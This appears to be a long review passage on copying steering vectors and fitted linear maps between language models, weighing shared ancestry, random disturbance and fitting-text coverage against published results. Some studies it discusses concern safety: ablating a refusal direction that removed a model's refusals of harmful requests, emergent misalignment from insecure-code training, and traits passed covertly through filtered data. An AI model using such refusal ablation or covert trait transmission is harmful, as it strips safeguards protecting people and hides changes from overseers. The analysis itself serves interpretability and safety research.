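Emotion vectors from InternVL3.5 worked unchanged in Qwen3-VL, probably because the two models have a common origin. Shared ancestry could explain other successful transfers. If two models descend from the same weights, later training may have left their axes mostly as they were. A vector would then work in both, but its success would not be evidence about language models in general.

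A transfer may also succeed regardless of the vector's direction, since any large enough vector may disturb the model and change the behaviour researchers are measuring.

If successful transfer depends on shared ancestry, it should work between closely related models and fail between unrelated ones. Random vectors of equal size should work about as well as the transferred vector if general disturbance explains the effect.

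### Copying vectors between relatives

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that signals optimised in a model's representation space transfer to another model only when the two models' geometries align, whereas signals made of ordinary input, such as text, can transfer without this alignment. Sibling models, which are trained further from the same weights, are the most likely to have aligned geometries already.

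Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, copied steering vectors between models within three related groups. Each group has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, and the two Qwen groups also have a version specialised in mathematics. The researchers kept the models' weights fixed and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector for every layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14% to 43%, about as much as retraining the whole model did.

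The table gives recovery in percent when a target used a sibling's vectors unchanged.

| Target | From base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | – | 38 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 94 | – | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 36 | 21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 36 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 55 | – | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 32 | 5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 28 | – |
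| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 74 | – | – |

Recovery averaged 37% without any map, but vectors lost their effect when copied between McCann's versions of Pythia-70m, which differed only in their random starting weights. Descent from the same weights therefore seems to matter more for copying than similar training does. It doesn't guarantee success, though, since the mathematics model's vectors made the 7B instruct model worse.

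In all three groups, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruct model than the other way around. This may partly reflect how recovery is calculated. If an instruct model gains less from its own vectors, the same improvement from transferred vectors counts as a larger share of that gain.

A random vector is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so disturbance is a poor explanation for the larger gains. Some of the smaller gains could come simply from a better first word in the answer. Sinii and colleagues found that the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly makes the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, more than a third of the improvement from the full set of vectors. Vectors from the instruct and base models recovered only 5% and 32% of that improvement in this model, so a better first word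 could be enough to explain their gains.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried copying between much less similar models. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They found a refusal direction v of length 1 in LLaDA and removed it from every hidden state h:

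h − (h·v)v.

Removing the direction reduced LLaDA's refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0%. The direction also worked on Chinese translations of the requests. Removing the same direction from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right, did not measurably change refusals.

The researchers concluded that the direction reflects representations specific to diffusion models. But copying the direction to Llama would also fail if Llama had an exact counterpart on different axes. The copied direction would then be arbitrary in Llama, and an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, so removing it should change very little.

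Related models can also differ in how well they respond to steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a relative trained to reason at length before answering, using a direction related to cognitive biases such as ignoring base rates. In Llama, changing the steering strength from +5 to −5 raised the share of biased answers from 31% to 69%. In R1-Distill, the share varied by only about 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend, although a probe could still detect the distinction in the hidden states.

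Liu and Sreedhar applied the same protocol to both models, so their result is mainly evidence about whether a steering procedure transfers, and weaker evidence about whether copied vectors do. They also did not calibrate the steering strength for R1-Distill, and they leave open whether a calibrated or more flexible intervention would work.

### Side effects that only relatives share

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes text unrelated to it, and a student model trained on that text still acquires the trait. This lets researchers compare steering vectors without moving any numbers between models, so they don't have to match the models' axes.

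In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out sequences that hinted at cats and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the cat 68% of the time, up from 2% before training.

The researchers traced the effect to a steering vector, the average difference between the teacher's hidden states with and without the instruction to love cats. Training moved the student's hidden states in a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the preference.

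Numbers could pass on a preference for cats if, for example, Qwen's cat vector happens to make the digit 7 slightly more likely. The teacher would then write a few extra 7s. A student with the same weights could learn to write them by shifting its hidden states along the cat vector, which would also make it prefer cats. In OLMo, a model from another developer, the cat vector might favour the digit 3 instead, so learning to write extra 7s would not push OLMo toward cats.

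Besides its intended effect, a steering vector changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens in ways that depend on the particular model. Blank and colleagues call these changes the vector's "model-specific components". Filtering the text removes signs of the intended effect but leaves signs of these other changes. The researchers did not split the vector itself into shared and model-specific parts, so the term is best understood as describing the vector's effects.

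They tested the idea with vectors for ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They always steered each model with its own vector, and measured whether this helped it predict text that either model had written under the same trait. If L₀ is the average prediction error without steering and L₁ the error with it, the score is

(L₀ − L₁) / L₀.

The vectors most reliably improved predictions of text from their own model. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict and had no effect on text in which Qwen expressed the trait openly. But between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and its reasoning sibling, the vectors helped in every combination. Steering the Instruct model reduced its error by 61% on text in which it expressed the trait openly, and by 57% on the same kind of text from its sibling.

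The same pattern appeared in trained students. Neither Qwen nor OLMo picked up a preference for cats, dogs or tigers from the other's numbers. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters did not learn to prefer cats from the 7B model's numbers either. Their share of answers naming cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points, compared with +65.7 points for the 7B student. Sharing a developer and model family was therefore not enough for the preference to transfer.

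These failures are better evidence of private structure than the failure of copied vectors, because a difference in axes can't easily explain them. In the quarter-turn example, the two models' own cat vectors would have exactly the same effect on the probability of each number, so each model could in principle learn from the other's sequences.

But the structure specific to each model concerns side effects. Two models' cat vectors can both produce a love of cats but differ in all their other effects. Scherbakov and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the side effects of two models' own vectors for the same word. A transferred vector could therefore recover the full intended effect even if the models' other responses to it have little in common.

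### Transfers that random vectors can match

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested the disturbance explanation directly. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed took one small model each from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and trained all four on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code.

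The measure of misalignment was how many replies to 115 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming, contained code or referred to insecure programming. Each original model gave 4 such replies, and after training the number was between 43 and 76. This measure captures stray code but not harmful advice as such.

For each model, Syed computed a vector by subtracting the original model's average last-layer hidden state from the trained model's average on the same prompts. Subtracting this vector while the trained model ran should reduce the stray code. Syed also used maps fitted by ridge regression to transfer the vectors between all 12 ordered pairs of models.

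The next test compared each vector that worked with three control directions of equal length: a random one, one orthogonal to the vector, and one from the wrong layer or source. A vector passed a control if the control direction had less than half the vector's effect. The table shows the native vectors and the six transfers that clearly reduced stray code.

| Vector | Replies with code, before | After | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
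|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, native | 70 | 32 | pass | pass | pass |
| Llama, native | 83 | 32 | pass | pass | pass |
| Ministral, native | 55 | 17 | pass | pass | pass |
| Gemma, native | 49 | 28 | fail | pass | pass |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | fail | pass | fail |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | fail | fail | fail |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | fail | fail | pass |
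| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | fail | fail | fail |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | fail | fail | fail |

The vector transferred from Qwen to Llama removed stray code from 46 replies, about 90% as many as Llama's own vector did. But a random control vector of the same length had at least half the transferred vector's effect, both here and in five other transfers. The remaining six transfers changed at most one reply.

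The native vectors passed every control in three families. Gemma's native vector is borderline because it failed against one random vector and passed against three others.

Syed suggests that the transferred vectors worked because the target models are sensitive to disturbance near the misalignment direction. This is hard to reconcile with the native tests, in which random and orthogonal vectors changed hardly any replies in the same models. The most obvious explanation is a difference in vector length. Syed gave each control the same length as the vector it was testing, so if the transferred vectors were much longer than the native ones, their controls were too.

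Syed's other figures fit this explanation. Measured relative to the normal spread of hidden states, training moved Gemma's states by 614 units, Qwen's by 96, Ministral's by 24 and Llama's by 19. The number of effective transfers out of each model follows the same order, with three from Gemma, two from Qwen, one from Ministral and none from Llama. A map that matches the spread in two models would turn a relatively large shift in the source into a long vector in the target. Gemma and Qwen, which Syed describes as good "donors", may simply have produced longer vectors. Comparing the lengths would easily test this.

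Disturbance is also more likely to work at the point where Syed steered. Syed changed only the last layer's output at the last token of the prompt. The model uses that hidden state only to choose the first token of its reply, so the vectors must have worked by changing how replies began. A large random vector can also change the first token, and a reply that begins with an ordinary word may be less likely to turn into code.

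Disturbance can also remove a behaviour more easily than create a specific one. Even the native vectors were bad at creating stray code. Adding them to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and left it at 4 in the other three. Transfers that produce something specific, such as Chen and colleagues' language vectors, are therefore harder to explain as disturbance. Xing and colleagues' transfer of emotion vectors from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL is also hard to explain by shared ancestry, because the two models come from different families.

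Syed's transfers don't show that the four families lack a common misalignment direction. Syed fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts, although the hidden states have well over a thousand dimensions. Later work also attributes many failures to the text used for fitting. Syed recommends nonlinear methods such as crosscoders instead, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder transfer did not include random controls either.

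Some of the smaller effects are also uncertain. Two unsteered runs of the same trained model differed by up to 11 replies, so the reduction of 13 replies in the transfer from Ministral to Llama is barely larger than the variation between runs.

Syed also trained another copy of Qwen on secure code, as a control to show that the native direction reflects insecure code in particular. This copy showed no shift, with an effect size of exactly 0.0. But almost any training should move the hidden states a little, so it would be worth checking that this training took effect.

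Even a vector that outperforms random ones may work more crudely than it appears to. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on steering within single models, reports that late-layer vectors appeared to correct models' failure to recognise contradictions. The vectors worked much like a bonus added directly to the scores of certain answer words, and accuracy on entailment rules, which the models had already mastered, fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. Testing unrelated abilities can reveal this problem when a comparison with random vectors cannot.

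### What a success rate hides

Agarwal (2026) compared carried and native vectors across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Pinto reports success rates of 71.0% for carried vectors, 68.0% for native vectors, 67.3% for a universal direction and 65.7% for a baseline.

The carried vectors' advantage over native ones is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The test included only five models and could easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't establish that carried vectors are as good as native ones.

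The baseline is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. Native vectors beat it by only 2.3 points, while carried vectors beat it by 5.3. Measured from the baseline, recovery would be 230%, mostly because the native vectors added so little.

A success rate also leaves out the size of each effect. If seven transfers out of ten improve a score by 1 point and the other three lower it by 3 points, the success rate is 70% but the average effect is −0.2 points. Similarly, Agarwal's 71.0% success rate is for the best positive strength for each pair of models, while the same method's average effect at one fixed strength was −0.004, or practically zero.

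Choosing the best strength can produce part of this gap. Suppose a vector does nothing, so its true success rate is 50%, and researchers test it at four strengths with 50 prompts each. Chance will move each measured rate by about 7 points, and the highest of the four will average about 57%. In Agarwal's study, the number of usable strengths ranged from one to four depending on the model and method, so some combinations had more chances to produce a high rate by chance. Pinto notes that the published data don't show how much of the gap is due to this selection. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and measuring success on another would avoid the problem.

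Pinto found a related problem when moving vectors from ordinary chat to agent work with tools in the same model. The usual measure divides a vector's effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat. Depending on the steering strength, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.59 to 3.88 in one test with OLMo 2 7B, so the same vector could seem weaker or stronger in the agent setting than in chat.

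Pinto instead tested many strengths and compared the points at which the vector reached half its full effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector needed 62% as much strength to reach that point in the agent setting as in chat. Researchers could compare a carried vector with a native one of equal length in the same way. This would distinguish a carried vector that works but needs more strength from one that can't produce the full effect at any strength.

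### A close fit without a gain

When success is measured by the number of correct answers, disturbance usually lowers a model's score. Zhang and Xin (2026) used this measure in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, although they transferred whole hidden states instead of steering vectors. They gave Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M the same 396 questions, each of which required combining several facts from a text. For each question, they converted the smaller model's hidden states with a linear map and inserted them about two thirds of the way through the larger model.

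The map fitted well by the usual measures. After the researchers scaled all vectors to equal length, the converted states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own states. The table shows how often the larger model's reply contained the right answer.

| What Zhang and Xin inserted | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 |
| The larger model's own hidden states | 8.8 |
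| A small addition of the converted states | 9.3 |
| A 30% blend of converted states | 4.9 |
| Converted states in place of its own | 0.3 |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8 |
| Converted states from a different question | 0.5 |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0 |

The small addition improved accuracy by 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +1.3. Replacing the hidden states ruined the answers, even when the replacements had the right length. States from the right question did hardly any better than states from the wrong one. Zhang and Xin conclude that a close match between hidden states doesn't ensure that the receiving model can use them.

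The lack of improvement is weak evidence against transfer, however. The larger model had already processed the same text and question, so even perfectly converted states from a smaller model might have added nothing useful. The small addition used only a hundredth of the converted vector, at most about 1% of the hidden state's normal length, so it was unlikely to change much.

The damage from full replacement is more informative. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an angle of 14 degrees and an error about a quarter as long as the vector itself. Hidden states also tend to share a large common component, which can make the cosine high even when the map misses the details that distinguish one question from another. Replacement can work between some models, as Chen and colleagues showed with a hybrid of the 9B and 2B Gemma models, but a high cosine alone is not enough to predict when it will.

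## How the text used to fit a map limits transfer, November 2026

Zhang and Xin found that a map can closely match the target model's hidden states and still transfer nothing useful. One possible cause is that the texts used to fit the map hardly differ along the relevant direction. Most earlier studies fitted their maps on one kind of text, and Oozeer and colleagues used the task's own data, so it was hard to tell how much the choice of text affects transfer. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong and colleagues kept the models and directions the same and varied the text.

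### Eleven models and three kinds of direction

The 11 models come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. Pairing each model as the source with every other as the target gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, Armstrong and colleagues scaled all hidden states to length 1 and fitted a ridge regression from the source's states to the target's, without labels.

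They then transferred three kinds of direction. The first was the refusal vector, which they added to the target while it answered 64 harmless requests not used to make the vector. The second was a correctness direction, made from 50 multiple-choice questions by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the state for the right one. As a probe, it picks the answer whose hidden state lies furthest along the direction. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The third was a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews.

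Mistral-7B refused just 9% of harmful requests to begin with, so for refusal the researchers used it only as a source, which left 100 pairs. They repeated the main experiments five times with newly drawn prompts and control directions.

### What each map transferred

The table gives recovery in percent for refusal and correctness, and the probe's accuracy for sentiment. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The "task texts" are 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, the possible answers to 200 questions from each dataset for correctness, and 256 film reviews for sentiment. None of these texts were used to make or test a direction.

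| Map fitted on | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same questions, nonlinear map | 54 | 27 | 74 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary questions and task texts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Task texts only | 101 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| 600 arithmetic problems | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
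| Control: random source direction, mapped | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

The ordinary questions came from nine domains, including law, programming and Spanish. A map fitted on them transferred about half of the refusal effect, though the share ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the 5,400 questions raised average recovery to 102%. Of the 500 runs with such small additions, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect. A map fitted on arithmetic problems alone transferred almost none of the effect.

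In one example, Llama-3.1-70B declined to name three jobs related to computer programming when steered with its own refusal vector. It answered normally when steered with a vector carried over from Qwen2.5-7B through the map fitted only on ordinary questions. When the map was also fitted on harmful and harmless instructions, the model declined in the same words as with its own vector.

The 102% applies to one steering strength per target. In a single run over the whole range of strengths, the carried vectors had 95% of the native effect with task texts and 67% without. Subtracting the carried direction from the target's hidden states also reduced its refusals of harmful requests.

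The large negative figures for ARC reflect only the starting point from which recovery is measured. This is the targets' accuracy without any direction, when they choose the answer to which they assign the highest probability. It was about 57%, and the native direction adds only about 22 points. A random direction reduces the targets to guessing among roughly four answers, which gives about 25% accuracy. Falling from 57% to 25% therefore counts as −145%, because the 32-point loss is divided by the 22-point gain.

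The ARC result also shows that fitting the map on text about the right subject isn't enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery was only 16%. The correctness direction is applied to the hidden state after a question and a possible answer, whereas the map was fitted on questions alone.

When the map was fitted on text that included task texts, refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and between model families, so shared ancestry doesn't explain these results. Large differences in size also had little effect. A vector from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and a vector transferred in the other direction recovered 96%. The two smallest targets reached 97% and 102%, although Agarwal had found that transfer gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters.

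### Building the direction in the target instead

The 102% is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the added prompts almost define the refusal direction by themselves. Fitting the map used no labels, but someone had to choose the harmful and harmless instructions. Anyone with those two sets can find the direction without a source model, by running the target on both and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's.

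Armstrong and colleagues made this comparison for all three kinds of direction. In the table, "without labels" means the direction in which the target's hidden states vary most for the added texts. The figures are recovery in percent, except for sentiment, where they are percentage points above or below the accuracy of the target's own probe.

| Direction | Added texts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
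|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103 | 92 | 97 |
| Refusal | 256 of each kind | 102 | 97 | 100 |
| ARC | 10 questions | 44 | −76 | 70 |
| ARC | 200 questions | 88 | −14 | 109 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91 | 81 | 96 |
| TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98 | 86 | 101 |
| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Transfer therefore saves no labelling for refusal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this, but value the result as evidence that the mechanism behind refusal corresponds across models. However, an extreme example shows that high recovery requires much less than a corresponding mechanism.

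Recovery can be 100% even if the source shares nothing with the target except the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, the source "model" could turn each prompt into a single number, +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it isn't. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the best-fitting linear map from this number to the target's hidden states multiplies it by half the difference between the target's average states for harmful and harmless prompts. The source's refusal direction is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the map turns it into the full difference, which is the target's own refusal vector.

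The objection applies most directly to the map fitted only on task texts. It doesn't apply to the 54% from ordinary questions, because no one had chosen those questions to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. That lower figure is therefore better evidence of shared structure, especially as the controls recovered at most 1%. Armstrong and colleagues sent random source directions through the map fitted on ordinary questions but not through the map with task texts. The weak effect of the other controls still makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation there too.

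Correctness on ARC gives even stronger evidence that the map carries information from the source. The target's hidden states for the unlabelled answers vary mostly in ways unrelated to correctness, so using their main direction of variation did worse than using no direction. The direction carried over from the source recovered 88%, about as much as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. The information about which answers are right must have come from the source's labels, and the map must have placed it correctly in the target. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the target's main direction of variation already gave 86%.

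### How ridge regression shrinks a direction

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences with a short calculation. Ridge regression has an exact solution, which depends on how much the source's hidden states vary in each direction over the fitting texts. The matrix

K = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ

records this variation, and the fitted map is

M = [Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ] (K + λI)⁻¹.

Suppose that the two models correspond perfectly apart from random noise, so that t = As + b + noise for some fixed matrix A. If the noise averages out, the part in square brackets equals AK. The map then turns a steering vector v into

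Mv = A K(K + λI)⁻¹ v,

whereas the target's own vector is Av. The two differ only by the factor K(K + λI)⁻¹, which shrinks v before A converts it. Along an axis where the fitting texts have variation k, it multiplies v by k/(k + λ). This is close to 1 if k is much larger than λ, and close to 0 if k is much smaller.

Suppose a model has two numbers per hidden state, λ = 1, and A leaves every vector unchanged, so the correct result is v itself. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the fitting texts have a variation of 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The fitted map multiplies the first number by 99/100 and the second by 1/2, giving (0.594, 0.4). The original vector points 53 degrees from the first axis and the transferred one 34 degrees, so the direction is off by 19 degrees. Rescaling the vector to its original length doesn't correct this, because it doesn't change the ratio between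 the two numbers.

More data along the first axis would change almost nothing. But if a few added texts raise the variation along the second axis from 1 to 9, the vector becomes (0.594, 0.72) and the error drops below 3 degrees. This is presumably why 32 instructions could do more for refusal than 5,400 ordinary questions, which vary a lot in other ways but relatively little in how harmful they are.

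### The coverage score

The coverage score measures how much of the vector's length survives the shrinking:

c = ‖K(K + λI)⁻¹v‖ / ‖v‖.

In the example, (0.594, 0.4) has length 0.72 and v has length 1, so coverage is 0.72. Apart from the choice of λ, computing the score requires only the source's hidden states, and it never requires labels from the target.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if θ is the angle between the expected carried vector and the expected native vector, then

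sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖v‖ / ‖Av‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any vector, so κ is 1 if A stretches v by that much and larger if it stretches v less. The proof bounds the length of the part of v that the shrinking removes. Along each axis, the share kept and the share removed add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The removed part is therefore at most √(1 − c²) times the length of v. Converting it to the target's coordinates stretches it by at most a factor of ‖A‖, and comparing the result with the length of Av gives the bound.

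The proposition assumes that the same linear relation holds for the fitting texts and the texts that define the vector, and that the noise averages zero for every source hidden state. It does not apply to pairs of models without such a relation. Armstrong and colleagues found some support for the assumption, since a nonlinear map predicted the target's hidden states only slightly better than a linear one, and separate linear maps for small groups of similar texts brought almost no further gain.

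The bound can also be loose. In the example, κ is 1, so the bound is 44 degrees, while the true error is 19. If both axes had a variation of 1, the vector would shrink to (0.3, 0.4) and coverage would fall to 0.5, but the direction would be exactly right. With a large κ, the bound may allow any error, even when coverage is high. Transfer may therefore fail when coverage is low, but it won't necessarily.

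The average scores rise as the fitting texts come closer to the task.

| Map fitted on | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary questions and the smallest set of task texts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
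| Ordinary questions and all task texts | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and for both sets of correctness questions, but only 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. The low-coverage runs probably used mostly maps fitted on arithmetic, so much of the difference may come from that one unsuitable kind of text.

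A coverage score doesn't mean the same thing for every direction. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the TruthfulQA direction had a coverage of 0.64 and a recovery of 77%, while the refusal direction had a higher coverage, 0.88, but a recovery of 54%.

Coverage also doesn't help to choose between models. Among the 100 refusal pairs with a map fitted on ordinary questions, its correlation with recovery was −0.05. Coverage indicates whether the text is suitable, but it leaves out A, on which the correspondence between two models depends. Armstrong and colleagues had more success choosing a source by inserting converted hidden states for ordinary questions into the target and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that caused the least change for each target raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Picking the best source in hindsight would have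 given 80%.

All of this evidence concerns single directions in open models, two of which ran at reduced numerical precision. Armstrong and colleagues also tried the TruthfulQA and sentiment probes in four base models, where both transferred nearly completely when the map was fitted on task texts. They did not test sparse autoencoder features or mechanisms that involve several parts of a network, and these may need other kinds of map.

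### Maps that failed across domains

Coverage also offers a new reading of a result that had seemed to limit transfer severely. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps between 20 pairs of models on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They then tested each map on the other dataset. Their measure was

R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖tᵢ − t̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖tᵢ − t̄‖²,

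where t̂ᵢ is the map's prediction and t̄ is the average of the target's hidden states for the texts in the test. A perfect map scores 1, and always guessing that average scores 0.

Maps fitted and tested on the same dataset scored 0.34 on TruthfulQA and 0.26 on GSM8K. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA averaged −3.83 on GSM8K, those fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA, and all 20 pairs failed in both directions. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy "geometrically orthogonal latent subspaces", and that a map must be fitted on the domain where it will be used.

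A map that has learned nothing about the new domain can get such scores, even though they look like active interference. Suppose the target's hidden states for arithmetic problems have an average squared distance of 1 from their own mean, and this mean is a squared distance of 4 from the mean for TruthfulQA. A map that has learned nothing about the difference will predict something near the TruthfulQA mean. Its average squared error is then 1 + 4 = 5, so R² is 1 − 5/1, or −4.

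The later study supports this explanation. Across its 11 models, maps fitted on one of nine domains averaged 0.48 on new texts from the same domain and −1.94 on texts from the other eight. The score on other domains was only somewhat worse than the −1.44 for a map fitted on shuffled pairs of texts, which can do little more than predict an overall average.

One map fitted on all nine domains together scored 0.47 on average, almost as much as nine separate maps. A single linear map would be unlikely to do so well if the two models corresponded differently in each domain. However, the map needed data from every domain, since maps fitted on only eight averaged −0.62 on the ninth.

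The two interpretations overlap. If two domains varied in orthogonal directions, texts from one would not cover the directions in which the other varies, and a map fitted on one would fail on the other in this way. That failure would not show that the models have nothing in common in the second domain, or that no single map can serve both.

A negative R² also overstates the problem for steering, because it includes errors in the average hidden state, which cancel out when the map is applied to a direction. The map fitted on ordinary questions, without any harmful instructions, still transferred half of the refusal effect. But the arithmetic map failed almost completely, which shows that the matrix itself can also be inaccurate.

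### The failed controls of June 2026

The vectors Syed transferred did no better than random ones, possibly because the prompts used to fit the maps covered too few directions. There were 115 prompts, so the maps could carry over at most 115 dimensions of the source model's hidden states. The misalignment vector also separates two versions of a model rather than two kinds of prompt, so hidden states may vary little along it from prompt to prompt, even if the same prompts were used to define it.

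Poor coverage in the text used to fit the map would make the transferred vector point the wrong way, which could explain why it had no special effect. But it can't explain why random vectors of the same length removed so much stray code. A difference in vector length is still the more likely cause of that.

Armstrong and colleagues mention Syed's result as part of the mixed evidence that prompted their study, but they did not repeat the experiment or calculate coverage for its maps. Coverage is therefore only a possible reason for part of the failure. One could test it by refitting the maps on many more prompts, using hidden states from both before and after the training on insecure code, and scaling all vectors to the length of the native one.

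The later study gives little support to Syed's recommendation to use nonlinear maps. When fitted on ordinary questions, the nonlinear map recovered 54% of refusal, the same as the linear one. A more flexible map can't make up for text that lacks what the map needs to learn, although other nonlinear methods might do better than the one tested.

### When broad text is enough

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found a similar benefit from adding a few relevant texts when fitting a map between final layers. They trained a classifier on one model's representations, then gave it converted representations from another model. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries by topic, a map from a Qwen model to an OpenAI model gave 66.7% accuracy when fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews. Adding 128 DBpedia entries raised this to 95.8%, compared with 99.1% for a classifier trained and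 used in the OpenAI model. The gain was smaller on MNLI, where accuracy for one pair of models rose from 44.5% to 48.9%, far below the 65.0% for a classifier trained and used in the target model.

They also conclude that models correspond linearly only in their last one or two layers, because converted states from earlier layers produced meaningless text. But they appear to have passed those states to the target's final readout, skipping its remaining layers. The target's own middle-layer states might well fail that test too, so the result is weak evidence against the maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted at layers halfway through their models.

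General text sometimes works well on its own. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from language models to image generators. They made the direction from 1,000 pairs of descriptions that differed only in whether the scene was safe, such as a man lying still and a bloodied corpse on the same pavement. They fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and photo captions, and added the transferred direction to the part of each generator that processes the prompt.

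Automatic detectors flagged 30.7% of images from the generator Flux1-Schnell as unsafe without steering, 8.5% with the native direction, and 11.0% with a direction mapped from Llama-3.1-8B by ridge regression. The mapped direction thus achieved 89% of the native direction's reduction. With a random vector, the detectors flagged 28.1%. The evidence is weaker for two other generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, where a random vector produced 73% and 62% of the native effect, respectively, and made the images match their captions less well.

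Coverage could explain why harmless text was enough here. Text without unsafe requests can still vary along the direction from safe to unsafe, since encyclopedia articles describe wars and injuries, and captions describe bodies and clothing. Refusal may be harder because it depends on what the user is asking the model to do, which varies little across ordinary questions. But Poppi and colleagues did not calculate coverage, and the two studies differ in many other ways, including the amount of text and the use of averages over all tokens.

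### Using a rotation to avoid the loss

Ridge regression loses directions by shrinking them, so one might prefer a rotation, which never changes a vector's length. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which deals with factual judgements in different languages, proves that a ridge map without an offset shrinks any vector at right angles to all the fitting states to zero. With 750 fitting texts and thousands of dimensions, this includes most possible directions.

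The fitting texts don't determine where a rotation sends the directions they don't cover. In a small example in the paper, the rotation leaves the uncovered direction unchanged, which would be right only by chance if the two spaces used different axes. A full-length vector pointing the wrong way is no more useful than one shrunk to zero, and it may do more harm.

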